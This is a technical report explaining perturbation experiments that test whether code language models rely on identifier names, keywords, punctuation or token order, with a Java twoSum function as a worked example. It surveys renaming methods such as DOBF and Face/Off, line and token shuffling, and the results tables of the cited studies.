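# Testing whether code language models rely on identifiers or syntax by renaming, shuffling and deleting parts of the code

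## What the experiment asks, and the background it needs

A code representation model is a language model that turns source code into vectors of numbers, which other software uses to search, classify or generate programs. Source code contains words chosen by the programmer, words that belong to the programming language, and punctuation that groups them, all in an order that matters. A perturbation experiment tests how far a model's results depend on each of these features. The experimenter damages or replaces one of them, runs the model again and compares the scores.

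Huang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Program Translation via Code Distillation*, ran such an experiment with a model that had to find other solutions to the same programming problem, and illustrated it with a short Java function called `twoSum`. A close variant, with the same names, reads:

```java
public int[] twoSum(int[] nums, int target) {
    Map<Integer, Integer> dic = new HashMap<Integer, Integer>();
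    for (int i = 0; i < nums.length; i++) {
        if (dic.containsKey(target - nums[i]))
            return new int[] {dic.get(target - nums[i]), i};
        else
            dic.put(nums[i], i);
    }
    return null;
}
```

The function takes a list of whole numbers and a target, and returns the positions of two numbers that add up to the target. It goes through the list once. For each number, it calculates which other number would complete the sum and looks for it in `dic`, a table of the numbers it has already passed. If that number is there, the function returns both positions. If not, it stores the current number and its position in `dic`. Given the list 2, 7, 11 and a target of 9, it first stores 2 with position 0. It then reaches 7, looks for 2, finds it and returns positions 0 and 1.

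A programmer who has seen this exercise before would recognize it from the name `twoSum` alone. With the name hidden, they could probably still recognize it from the subtraction `target - nums[i]` and the table lookup. A model might rely on names, the pattern of keywords such as `for` and `if`, the arrangement of brackets, the order of the parts, or some combination of these. Huang and colleagues were designing a stripped-down form of code as an intermediate step in translating between programming languages, so they needed to know what they could remove.

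### Tokens and the syntax tree

A Java compiler first splits the source code into tokens, the smallest units of the language's grammar. Oracle's *Chapter 3. Lexical Structure*, part of the official definition of Java, sorts tokens into five classes and does not count spaces or comments as tokens. By those rules, this `twoSum` has 103 tokens.

| Class | In `twoSum` | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Separators | `(` `)` `[` `]` `{` `}` `,` `.` `;` | 47 |
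| Identifiers | `twoSum`, `nums`, `target`, `dic`, `i`, `Map`, `HashMap`, `Integer`, `length`, `containsKey`, `get`, `put` | 31 |
| Keywords | `public`, `int`, `new`, `for`, `if`, `else`, `return` | 13 |
| Operators | `=` `<` `>` `++` `-` | 10 |
| Literals | `0`, `null` | 2 |

Identifiers are names that the programmer chose, and keywords are words that the language reserves. The separators in the table are the structural symbols of the perturbation experiments. Oracle classes `null` as a literal rather than a keyword, and the angle brackets in `Map<Integer, Integer>` count as operators although they group things as brackets do. Anyone deleting keywords or brackets has to decide first how to treat such cases. Deleting every structural symbol also removes far more of the code than deleting every keyword does, nearly half the tokens of `twoSum` compared with about one in eight.

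After the tokens comes the parser, which arranges them in an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of which parts sit inside which. The body of the loop in `twoSum` gives this fragment:

```text
if statement
├── condition:  dic.containsKey(target - nums[i])
├── if true:    return new int[] {dic.get(target - nums[i]), i};
└── otherwise:  dic.put(nums[i], i);
```

Two tokens can be adjacent in the text but more than one step apart in the syntax tree. In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) give a Python example in which the keyword `if` is two steps from the variable in `if var1:` but three steps from it in `if var1 == var2:`. They compared these tree relations with the attention inside code models, which are the weights that determine how much information from one token is mixed into another. Attention reflected the relations among keywords and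 punctuation, and those among names, but few of the relations between the two groups. The models had between 110 million and 3.7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, so the result may not hold for larger and newer models. It does give some reason to treat names and syntax separately.

A language model's tokenizer cuts text into subwords, fragments that a training procedure selected by frequency without regard to grammar, so the model doesn't receive the compiler's tokens. The common procedure, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighbours that often occur together. The resulting subwords can cross the boundaries between the compiler's tokens. In an example from *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), a tokenizer splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. The programming language ignores a space after the dot, but adding one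 makes the tokenizer produce a dot and the whole word `factorial`, and this changed a model's translation of the program from wrong to correct.

Li and colleagues found more such flips when they changed only the spacing of code or the capitalisation style of its names. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the most accurate of the nine models they tested, switched between a right and a wrong output in about 6% of the affected cases. This slightly complicates every renaming experiment. Replacing `nums` with `VAR_0` removes a meaningful word, but it also changes the number and shape of the fragments that the model receives, which may account for part of any effect.

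### From tokens to one vector per program

The `twoSum` experiment used UniXcoder (Guo, Lu and colleagues, *UniXcoder*, 2022), a model built on the transformer, the standard design for language models. Each subword enters as a vector. A stack of layers then recomputes every vector using information from the other tokens, so the final vector for `i` in `nums[i]` reflects the surrounding code as well as the letter itself. These final vectors are the token embeddings.

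A search system needs one vector for the whole program. Mean pooling supplies it by averaging. If a program has n subwords with final vectors h₁ to hₙ, its embedding is

v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

To compare two programs with embeddings a and b, one takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value ranges from −1 to 1 and is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

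Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose program A has two subwords with vectors (1, 0) and (3, 2), which average to (2, 1), and program B has two with vectors (0, 1) and (2, 3), which average to (1, 2). The numerator is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, both lengths are √5, and the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. A third program with the average (4, 2) would score 1 against A, since only direction counts, and a fourth with the average (−1, 2) would score 0 against A.

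Taken alone, 0.8 means little. What counts is whether two solutions to the same problem score higher than two solutions to different problems.

Averaging the token vectors ignores their order, so (1, 0) followed by (3, 2) gives the same mean as (3, 2) followed by (1, 0). The order of the code can therefore affect the program's embedding only through the token vectors themselves, which the model computes using each token's position. Averaging also gives every token equal weight. If each of the 103 tokens of `twoSum` produced exactly one vector, nearly half of the vectors in the average would come from punctuation, although a bracket's vector also contains information from the names around it.

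How a model learned its embeddings also matters. Guo and colleagues trained UniXcoder using cosine similarity, so that two slightly different encodings of one program would be close together and other programs would be further away. They also trained it to generate the English comment for each piece of code. The full model scored 20.45 out of 100 on a test of using one piece of code to search for others. The score fell to 17.06 when they left syntax trees out of the training and to 12.81 when they left out the comments. Names are the part of code closest to ordinary English, so a model trained this way might well rely on them, but this is a guess from the design that the ablation did not test.

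### What a program does and what its names mean

*Knowledge as Code* (2026) describes two readers of source code, a machine that executes the program and a person who works out what it means. *NatGen* (2022) makes the same distinction between a formal channel, which compilers and interpreters use, and a natural channel of variable names and comments, which people use.

Renaming `nums` to `VAR_0` throughout a Java function like `twoSum` does not change the instructions the machine carries out. According to Oracle's *Chapter 2. The Structure of the Java Virtual Machine*, a running method finds its local variables by number. In `twoSum`, slot 0 holds the object that the function belongs to, slot 1 holds `nums` and slot 2 holds `target`. In a worked example from Oracle, the loop counter `int i` becomes "local variable 1", and the compiled instructions refer to it only by that number. According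 to the manual page for OpenJDK's *javac*, the standard Java compiler, the compiled file includes debugging information about local variables only if the programmer requests it.

Not every name can be changed this freely. Compiled code reaches other methods through symbolic references, so renaming `containsKey` would break the link to Java's library. The name `twoSum` can change, but only if all the code that calls the function is updated to match.

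People also rely on names when they read code, and this isn't considered a fault. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) had to replace variable names with short, almost indistinguishable ones to force its participants to reason from structure. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that descriptive names help programmers find certain defects faster, and that misleading cues in code can give them a false first impression. It distinguishes an identifier's nominal role, which is to mark which variable is which, from its descriptive role, which is to tell a reader what the variable is for. Any unique label can fill the nominal role.

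The descriptive role of names matters more in some programs than in others. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, gave GPT-4o a Python implementation of the game Minesweeper. With the original names, the model's summary identified the game and its winning conditions. After the researchers replaced only the names, the summary became a line-by-line account of updates to a grid. Some of the lost information, such as the idea of a mine, had been mainly in the names. `twoSum` is an easier case because its algorithm is standard, so the structure alone may be enough to identify it.

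### Altering one part and comparing scores

The experiment itself is a subtraction. Choose a readout, meaning a task and a score. Run the model on the original programs and on the altered ones, and take the difference:

dependence = score on original code − score on altered code

Huang and colleagues reason that the further the score falls, the more likely the damaged part holds core information. Shen and colleagues stress that dependence in this sense is a matter of degree. It varies with what is measured as much as with the model. For example, a model might need names to summarise a function but hardly need them to find a missing bracket.

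The subtraction measures the effect of an edit only if everything else stayed the same. Shen and colleagues check this for renaming by parsing the code before and after, and requiring the two syntax trees to be identical apart from the renamed tokens. This check can't be done when a deletion leaves text that the parser rejects.

Consistent renaming, which replaces a name at its definition and at every use, preserves behaviour, meaning the program still computes the same results. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) also covers control-flow flattening, which disguises a program by rearranging its structure without changing its results.

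Most shuffling and deletion either changes what a program does or leaves code that isn't a valid program. Some deletions are harmless. Deleting `else` from `twoSum` doesn't change its behaviour, because the branch before it has already returned. The braces around the loop body are also redundant, since the body is a single if-else statement. But no compiler will accept the function with all thirteen keywords deleted, and swapping any two of its statements breaks it.

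Consistent renaming doesn't change what a program computes, and the code still contains everything needed to work that out. If a model does worse on questions about the computation after renaming, its earlier result depended partly on the names, though the new subwords may account for a small part of the drop. Questions about a program's purpose are harder to interpret, because a person would also have trouble recognising a Minesweeper program without its vocabulary. A poorer summary from a model therefore doesn't show a weakness specific to models.

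A fall in score after a destructive change is harder to interpret. Removing every bracket and comma from `twoSum` leaves the line that returns the answer ending in `nums i i`, which a programmer would also have to puzzle over. The score may fall because the change removed information that any reader needs, or just because the text is unlike anything common in the model's training data (an out-of-distribution input).

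A score that stays high after an edit can be more informative than one that drops. With its lines in random order, `twoSum` no longer finds two numbers that add up to a target, or computes anything else. If a model still places the shuffled code next to other solutions of the same problem, it may in effect be recovering the original order. Or it may simply be matching on `twoSum`, `target` and `containsKey`, which all remain after the shuffle.

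## Replacing identifiers without changing what the program does

Renaming is the best controlled of the perturbations because it removes the programmer's words from the code without changing the computation. Search-and-replace isn't enough, since replacing every letter `i` in the code of `twoSum` would also damage `int`, `if` and `public`. The renaming has to follow the language's rules about which occurrences of a name refer to the same thing.

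### The procedure, applied to `twoSum`

1. Parse the code, so that names are separate from keywords, strings and comments.
2. List the names that the snippet itself defines, and record which definition each use refers to.
3. Map each definition to one new name that nothing else in the code already uses.
4. Replace the definition and all its uses in a single pass.
5. Check the result. It should parse, every use should still refer to the same definition as before, and the program should pass its tests.

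Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) used much the same method in *ObscuraCoder* to build about 55 million pairs of original and renamed code for training models. They parsed the code with Tree-sitter, which tolerates errors, because code from public repositories might not compile.

`twoSum` defines five names: the function's own, the parameters `nums` and `target`, and the local variables `dic` and `i`. Together they make up 21 of its 31 identifier occurrences. With neutral names, `twoSum` becomes `FUNC_0`, `nums` becomes `VAR_0`, `target` becomes `VAR_1`, `dic` becomes `VAR_2` and `i` becomes `VAR_3`, wherever they occur. The line that stores a number and its position, for example, changes like this:

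```java
dic.put(nums[i], i);              // before
VAR_2.put(VAR_0[VAR_3], VAR_3);   // after
```

Given the list 2, 7, 11 and a target of 9, the renamed code still returns positions 0 and 1. The test needs one change, since it now has to call `FUNC_0`.

Ten occurrences have not changed: `Map`, `HashMap`, `Integer` (four times), `length`, `containsKey`, `get` and `put`. They belong to Java or its library, and `HashMap`, `containsKey` and `put` are still enough to show that the function keeps a lookup table.

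The check on definitions in step 5 may look redundant if the code parses and passes its tests, but it isn't. *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* (2016) gives this example:

```c
int x;
int f(int y) { return y + x; }
```

Renaming `x` to `y` turns the last line into `return y + y`, and both names now refer to the parameter. If `x` holds 10, `f(3)` used to return 13 and now returns 6. Programmers call this error capture. The code still compiles, and its syntax tree keeps the same shape, so comparing tree shapes would not reveal the error. A test might also miss it, because if `x` holds 3, `f(3)` returns 6 both before and after the renaming. The renaming would be harmless if the function returned `y + 1`, because the function would not use the outer variable.

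*Language-Parametric Reference Synthesis (Extended)* (2025) requires each reference to resolve to the same declaration after the change as before. It cites several bugs in Eclipse 3.4, a programming environment, in which automatic edits broke this rule. As a simple precaution, the renaming tool in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) picks a name of the form varN only if that number is still free in the scope. Le and colleagues combined renaming that avoids capture with a check that the program still runs correctly.

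### Where the placeholders came from

The labels `FUNC_0` and `VAR_0` come from *DOBF* (Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues, 2021), a training method designed to be harder for code models than masked language modelling. Masked language modelling hides about 15% of the tokens in a text at random and trains a model to restore them. In code, many of the hidden tokens are commas, brackets and keywords, which are easy to guess. Hidden names are often easy too. If `queue` is hidden on the line that defines it, the model can copy the name from its use on the next line.

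DOBF hides only the names of classes, functions and variables, replacing every occurrence of a name with the same placeholder (`CLASS_0`, `FUNC_0`, `VAR_0`). The model reads the altered code and has to output a dictionary that maps each placeholder to its original name. Because every occurrence is hidden, the model can't copy the name and has to infer it from how the code uses it. In one example, a function explores a graph, and the only clue to one variable's name is how the function removes items from it. The variable is a queue if the function calls `.pop(0)`, which removes the oldest item, and a stack if it calls `.pop()`, which removes the newest. The trained model gave the right name in both cases.

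The same reasoning applies to a perturbation experiment. If one occurrence of `target` in `twoSum` were left unrenamed, the model could infer the meaning of `VAR_1` from it, and the program would no longer compile.

DOBF replaces each identifier with a set probability, p_obf, and if none are selected, it picks one at random to replace. It therefore replaces exactly one name at p_obf = 0 and every name defined in the file at p_obf = 1. At p_obf = 0.5, it would replace about 2.5 of the five names in `twoSum` on average, and would need the random pick about one time in 32.

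The setting had a large effect on what the model learned. When every name in a file was missing, the model recovered 45.6% of them exactly if it had been trained with all names hidden, but only 0.4% if it had been trained with one name hidden at a time. The version trained at 0.5 did reasonably well on both tasks, recovering 41.8% of names when all were missing and 61.1% when only one was. The gap between these last two figures also shows that the remaining names in a program help to identify a missing one.

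Roziere and colleagues studied name recovery mainly to prepare models for other tasks. Their best version, which also learned to repair code with deleted and shuffled tokens, translated 42.4% of Java test functions into working Python. GraphCodeBERT, an earlier model trained with information about how data moves through a program, translated 37.8%. The score for finding code from an English description rose from 0.377 to 0.397, on a scale where 1 means that the right result always comes first. Recognition of programs that do the same thing did not improve. The combined version scored 95.82 on that task, and the older CodeBERT scored 96.50.

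These models were small by present standards, and others have since improved on the method. Paul and colleagues trained models to translate between original and renamed code in both directions. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model solved 23.55% of a set of programming problems in several languages on the first attempt, compared with 20.32% for a DOBF model of the same size with a similar amount of training.

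Recovering the original names has proved hard on recent code. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptation of DOBF and three other older methods on 51 Java projects. These four methods averaged 1.86% exact recovery, and the best result from three newer language models was 16.42%. The task differs from the original one because it leaves out local variables and parameters, many of which have conventional names such as `i`. Exact matching is also strict. One model got no credit for proposing `getResource` where the programmer had written `getURL`. Even so, the low figures suggest that renaming removes information that a model can't easily reconstruct from the rest of the code.

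Each placeholder is a single token in DOBF's vocabulary, and Paul and colleagues likewise added their placeholders to the tokenizer. This doesn't carry over to most experiments, because a model that someone else trained will usually receive `VAR_0` as several tokens.

### Choosing the replacement names

Any unused name preserves behaviour, so the choice of name determines what the experiment tests. Shen and colleagues' renaming framework, Face/Off, has three standard conditions: similar, neutral and confusing names. They use a fourth, which permutes the names within a program, only in an exploratory test. Le and colleagues use neutral, visually ambiguous and misleading names, as well as names from another field. These choices might look as follows for `twoSum`.

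| Replacement | `twoSum` | `nums` | `target` | `dic` | `i` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | `findPair` | `values` | `goal` | `table` | `idx` |
| Neutral | `func0` | `var0` | `var1` | `var2` | `var3` |
| Visually ambiguous | `lIlI` | `lIIl` | `llIl` | `lIll` | `llII` |
| From another field | `cortisol` | `insulin` | `adrenaline` | `thyroxine` | `melatonin` |
| Misleading | `computeAverage` | `scores` | `weight` | `totals` | `day` |
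| Permuted | `target` | `dic` | `i` | `nums` | `twoSum` |

Replacing identifiers with similar names changes the spelling but keeps most of the meaning. This gives a rough idea of how much any renaming lowers performance, which is a useful baseline for the harsher conditions. Shen and colleagues sampled similar names using CodeBERT's internal vectors, so "similar" here means close together in that model's vector space. A programmer might not accept every replacement as a synonym.

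Neutral names remove nearly all the descriptive content but still distinguish one variable from another, and a prefix such as `func` or `var` still shows what kind of thing is named. This makes them the most direct test of whether a model needs the meaning of names. Random strings, such as `oe4yqk4cit2maq7t` in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), are a rougher alternative. They carry no meaning, but they also give no hint of the name's role, and a tokenizer is likely to cut them into many unusual pieces.

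Visually ambiguous names remove meaning and also make variables hard to tell apart. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* tested something similar on people, for whom the difficulty is obvious. A language model receives such names as long sequences of nearly identical fragments, so it may also lose track of which variable is which, even though it doesn't see the shapes of letters. If its score drops further than with neutral names, the extra loss probably comes from confusion between variables, since neither kind of name carries meaning.

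Replacement names can also be real words from a field unrelated to the program. Le and colleagues took some from medicine, such as `adrenaline_fd` and `glucagon_d6`. Like neutral names, these remove the original meaning, but they also suggest a different subject. If a model's summary of `twoSum` mentioned hormones, that would show the model had used the new names, whereas placeholders would leave no such evidence in the summary.

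Misleading names suggest a specific behaviour that the code doesn't have. Le and colleagues give the example of a function that adds numbers but is named `compute_max`. Face/Off takes its names from a randomly chosen second program and assigns them by type and order of appearance. In one case, it renamed a function that computes mean absolute deviation to `even_odd_count` and one of its variables to `even_count`. With this method, the experimenter knows what the wrong answer should look like and can measure whether the model's output moves towards the second program. But nobody checked how different the two programs were, so some of the borrowed names may fit by accident.

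Studies therefore use "misleading" for renamings of different strength. The human study included renaming a function from `fibfib` to `smoothArea`, a name that is meaningful and wrong but hardly suggests another reading of the code. Le and colleagues' definitions might class it as a name from another field.

Permuting the names keeps the same words in the program but attaches them to the wrong variables. This helps distinguish two ways of using names that the other conditions disrupt together. A model that uses only which words occur should perform almost as well as before, while one that uses each name to interpret a particular variable should make more errors. The names must all be replaced in a single pass, because changing `nums` to `dic` and then `dic` to `nums` would merge the two variables.

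Wang and colleagues use "shuffling" differently. Their example replaces `bubble_sort` with `aes_encryption`, which doesn't occur in the sorting program, so in this report's terms it is a misleading name. Readers comparing studies have to check the examples as well as the labels.

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, lists another variant that changes `count` to `count_var_1`, which keeps the meaning but adds clutter. Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, distinguish names drawn at random from names that an optimisation procedure selects because they make a particular model fail. Optimised names are useful for finding the worst case, but they are a poor measure of how much a model normally depends on names, because they may exploit a weakness unrelated to what the names mean.

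### Names that are hard to change safely

Some programs use their own identifiers as data. A Java program can load a class by passing its name as text to `Class.forName()`, a technique called reflection. If a tool renames the class without changing the text, the code still compiles but fails when it runs. Guardsquare's *ProGuard manual*, for a tool that shrinks Java programs and renames their identifiers, tells users to list such classes so that they keep their names. Android Developers' *Add keep rules* gives the same warning for code that converts objects to stored data and back, and for Java methods called from another language.

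Shen and colleagues leave out cases where a name can affect how the program runs. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023) is stricter and renames only local variables, because renaming anything else may alter the program's behaviour. This is safe, but it would leave the telltale name `twoSum` in place.

A snippet may also lack the information needed to rename its identifiers safely. Queyrut and colleagues describe a Java method, `registerGoals`, that calls the method of the same name in its parent class. The child's method overrides the parent's only if their names match, so both must be renamed together. Someone who has only the child's method can see that a parent class exists but can't rename the method there. Many examples in CodeSearchNet, a large collection of functions with their documentation, similarly depend on code that isn't included.

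Collisions take two forms. In the first, the program uses the same name for two things, as in the common Java line `this.name = name`, where one is a field and the other a parameter. Giving each its own placeholder produces `this.VAR_0 = VAR_1` and removes a hint that the two values are related. Paul and colleagues keep the hint by giving both the same label, so the line would become `this.ID_0 = ID_0`.

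The opposite collision arises when a tool gives the same new name to things that had different names. Commercial and open-source obfuscators, which disguise programs to protect them from copying, do this routinely. Queyrut and colleagues show a case in which a method named `first` and a field named `index` both become `b`. Java distinguishes them by their position in the code, so the program still works, but a model now also has to work out which `b` is meant. Obfuscation is therefore not equivalent to neutral renaming, even though both preserve behaviour. To score their models, Queyrut and colleagues had to keep a private record that gave every definition its own number.

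Old names can also survive in documentation. If a function is renamed `func0` but its description still reads "twoSum returns two positions", a model that has to match the two may fail because of the inconsistency, or succeed because the description reveals the original name. Shen and colleagues replaced the function's name wherever it appeared exactly in the description, but left parameter names there because they might contain information needed for the task. The replacement affected only 2 of their 600 descriptions, so it can't explain much of any change in the average. They also removed parameter lists, usage examples and web links from the comments. For code completion, they withheld the problem description.

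When their renaming program failed on a sample, Shen and colleagues finished the renaming by hand, so that every condition contained the same 600 programs. Dropping the failed samples would likely have left a simpler set of programs, because renaming tools tend to fail on complicated ones.

### How much the library names give away

DOBF also left library names unchanged, and its examples show how useful they are to a model. For a Java function whose name was hidden, the model's first choice was `deleteFile`. The body called `Files.delete` and contained the error message "Error deleting file", which renaming doesn't change either. For a function that called `Files.createDirectories`, the model proposed `createDir`. Library names aren't always necessary, though, since the model also recognised a Fibonacci function that called no library code and had only short variable names such as `a`, `b`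 and `tmp`.

Hiding library names completely would break the program, so a perturbation experiment that needs working code has to find another way to hide them. Paul and colleagues accepted broken code in about a quarter of their training samples, where they also replaced the names of imported libraries because they wanted models to learn what the libraries do.

Shen and colleagues added an assignment before the code to give each external function a new local name, and then used that local name everywhere else. In Python, for instance, the line `var7 = json.loads` lets the rest of the program call `var7`. The program behaves as before, and the original name appears only once, away from the places where it was informative.

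The added lines might lower the score even if the names made no difference. For comparison, Shen and colleagues therefore inserted a similar block of dead code (code that has no effect on the result) without moving any names. The task was to decide whether a description matched a program. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Original code | Original, with dead code | Neutral local names, with dead code | Neutral local names, external names moved |
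|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.27 | 64.00 | 56.15 | 53.70 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.96 | 93.10 | 88.11 | 85.86 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.52 | 89.69 | 86.60 | 83.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 | 87.75 | 79.34 | 75.51 |

The effect of moving the external names, which is the difference between the last two columns, ranges from 2.3 to 3.8 percentage points. When the models wrote one-sentence summaries instead, the scores also fell in every case, but by less than one point out of 100.

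GPT-3.5-turbo's results show why the dead-code comparison was necessary. With neutral local names and no added code, it scored 71.46 in this test. Moving the external names lowered the score to 53.70, but dead code alone accounts for more than 15 of the almost 18 points lost. (Shen and colleagues give 67.61 for the first condition in their main results, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the last two columns.) The other three models lost less than one point when dead code was added to the original programs, so the comparison might have seemed unnecessary if only those models had been tested.

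The 2.5 points that remain for GPT-3.5-turbo are also hard to interpret. Half of the descriptions were wrong, so a model that rejected every one would score 50. GPT-3.5-turbo's score was already close to that, at 56.15, so it had little room to fall.

The few points measured for the other models probably underestimate how much external names contribute, because each name still appears in the added assignment, where a capable model can look it up. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at tracing a new name back to the original. In `twoSum`, the equivalent step would be to wrap `containsKey`, `get` and `put` in methods with neutral names, but the wrappers would still contain the original names.

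### Which names matter most

Shen and colleagues also compared names by their role in the program. They replaced one randomly chosen identifier in each snippet, had a model summarise the code, and scored the summary with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference sentence's wording reappears in the same order.

| Replaced name | Average ROUGE-L | Average occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 16.78 | 1.11 |
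| Parameter | 18.49 | 3.26 |
| Local variable | 19.03 | 2.47 |

Replacing a function's name reduced the model's performance the most, although it changed the fewest places in the code. We would expect this if the name often summarizes the function. The words inside a name such as `deleteFile` are likely to appear in a description of the function too. The model is very unlikely to have been copying complete names into its answers, since so few of the reference descriptions contain one.

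Shen and colleagues give no score for the same snippets with nothing replaced, so their test ranks the three roles but doesn't measure dependence on any of them. Function names also appear at the top of the code, unlike variables, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of meaning.

Wang and colleagues grouped the names differently and got a compatible result. They tested GraphCodeBERT on finding Java code from an English description, fine-tuning a separate model for each kind of renaming. The score with the original names was 70.36 out of 100. Replacing variable names with random strings lowered it to 67.73, replacing the names of called functions lowered it to 69.84, and replacing the names of the functions being defined lowered it to 60.89.

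Replacing all three kinds at once lowered the score to 17.42, a loss of about 53 points, while the losses from replacing each kind separately add up to less than 13. The names evidently carry overlapping information, so a search model may still find enough in `nums` and `target` when the function's name is replaced. An experiment that replaces only one name, or one kind of name, can therefore make a model look far less dependent on identifiers than it is.

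## Shuffling lines and tokens

Shuffling changes the arrangement of a program but keeps its vocabulary, the reverse of renaming. The conclusions we can draw about a model from a shuffling experiment depend on how much order the shuffle removes and what the experimenter compares the shuffled code with.

### Four ways to shuffle `twoSum`

The most destructive method puts all 103 tokens of `twoSum` into random order. The result might begin `) int ; dic [ nums return ,`. This shuffle preserves only which tokens occur and how often.

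Shuffling whole lines is milder:

```java
            dic.put(nums[i], i);
    return null;
public int[] twoSum(int[] nums, int target) {
        else
    }
    for (int i = 0; i < nums.length; i++) {
            return new int[] {dic.get(target - nums[i]), i};
}
    Map<Integer, Integer> dic = new HashMap<Integer, Integer>();
        if (dic.containsKey(target - nums[i]))
```

Shuffling lines keeps the order of tokens within each line. `twoSum` has 102 pairs of neighbouring tokens, and only the nine that span a line break can change, so at least 93 remain. A programmer could probably reassemble the function from the shuffled lines.

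An experimenter can also shuffle just a few consecutive lines. Here the two lines on either side of the `else` have changed places:

```java
public int[] twoSum(int[] nums, int target) {
    Map<Integer, Integer> dic = new HashMap<Integer, Integer>();
    for (int i = 0; i < nums.length; i++) {
        if (dic.containsKey(target - nums[i]))
            dic.put(nums[i], i);
        else
            return new int[] {dic.get(target - nums[i]), i};
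    }
    return null;
}
```

This version still compiles, but it crashes when given the list 2, 7, 11 and a target of 9. It looks for 7 in an empty table, doesn't find it, and tries to return its position anyway. Yet it contains every original token and 100 of the 102 neighbouring pairs.

The fourth method moves only the identifiers. If each occurrence moves independently, `dic.put(nums[i], i);` might become `length.i(target[Integer], nums);`. One variable then has different names in different places, so the code no longer works. The consistent permutation from the table of replacement names turns the same line into `nums.put(dic[twoSum], twoSum);`, which preserves the code's behaviour.

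The labels in published work don't always match these definitions. *Is Next Token Prediction Sufficient for GPT?* (Huang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of "token shuffled" code in which most tokens have moved only a few places and the whole first line, including the name `twoSum`, is still in order.

### Swaps that leave the program unchanged

Some shuffles do no damage. Suppose that `twoSum` began like this:

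```java
int n = nums.length;
Map<Integer, Integer> dic = new HashMap<Integer, Integer>();
```

Either line could come first, so an experimenter who counted the swapped version as broken would penalise a model for correctly treating the two versions as equivalent.

*SpecEval* (2024) gives three conditions under which two statements are independent. Let def be the set of variables that a statement sets, and use the set that it reads:

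def₁ ∩ def₂ = ∅
use₁ ∩ def₂ = ∅
def₁ ∩ use₂ = ∅

In other words, the statements never set the same variable, and neither reads a variable that the other sets. The first line above sets `n` and reads `nums`, while the second sets `dic` and reads nothing, so all three conditions hold.

*Loop Quasi-Invariant Chunk Motion by peeling with statement composition* (2017) notes in a formal treatment that swapping two statements can change a program's behavior even if the second reads nothing that the first sets. For example, reversing `last = i; i = 0;` would always make `last` zero.

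Swapping two statements that share no variables can still change what a program does. The loop in `twoSum` and the final `return null;` have no variables in common, but if the `return` came first, the loop would never run. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* therefore also rules out control dependence, where one statement determines whether the other runs, and swaps statements only within a basic block, a stretch of code with no branches.

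Whether the swaps should be harmless depends on the purpose of the experiment. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) wanted harmless swaps, so they swapped independent blocks in the first three quarters of a program and ran the result against its tests. They had a model write the last quarter, which it should do equally well in either order. Huang and colleagues wanted harmful swaps, so they used dependency analysis to discard the harmless ones from their training data and required every shuffled program in their test to have changed logic or a serious bug.

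### A shuffled copy against another author's solution

Huang and colleagues suspected that language models treat code as an unordered collection of keywords. To test this, they gave a model a Java program and two candidates, only one of which did the same thing as the original. They drew 16,326 triples from a public collection of competition programs. Each triple contained an original program, another solution to the same problem, and a solution to a different problem. They also made two copies of each original, one with neutral names and one with a few consecutive lines shuffled.

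They compared mean-pooled embeddings by cosine similarity to see which candidate was closer to the original. The table gives the percentage of triples in which the equivalent program was closer, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Other solution against unrelated program | Renamed copy against unrelated program | Other solution against line-shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 66.91 | 1.54 | 36.82 |
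| with continued training | 79.60 | 35.13 | 59.40 |
| Code Llama 13B | 66.43 | 1.83 | 26.08 |
| with continued training | 77.96 | 35.54 | 50.54 |
| StarCoder 15B | 67.19 | 3.08 | 44.72 |
| with continued training | 80.48 | 38.11 | 68.36 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 94.40 | 33.97 | 34.95 |

In the most striking result, Code Llama 7B placed a solution to a different problem closer to the original program than the original's renamed copy in more than 98% of cases. The embeddings clearly depended on names, or at least on how the names looked. But the renamed copy was full of labels like `V0`, while the other two programs were ordinary human-written code. Other solutions to the same problem and unrelated programs both had an average similarity to the original of about 0.95, so a small shift common to all code with such labels could have decided most of the comparisons.

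Code Llama and StarCoder, both from 2023, were built to generate text, so they may simply produce poor embeddings. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which was built to produce embeddings, was far better at telling related programs from unrelated ones, but it still ranked the shuffled copy higher about two times in three.

Huang and colleagues also asked models in a prompt to pick the candidate "most relevant" to the original. The prompt included a worked example in which the right answer was a renamed copy and the wrong one had two lines swapped. Code Llama and StarCoder still had trouble with renamed and shuffled code, which they took as evidence that weak embeddings weren't the cause. The wording leaves some doubt, since a person might reasonably call a nearly identical text the most relevant one, even if it has a bug. The worked example hints at the intended meaning, but a model has to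 infer the rule from a single case.

### Whether the models ignored order

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models rely mainly on "unordered key tokens". The comparison with shuffled copies is weak evidence for this, because the wrong answer is a near copy of the original program, while the right answer is a program by another author.

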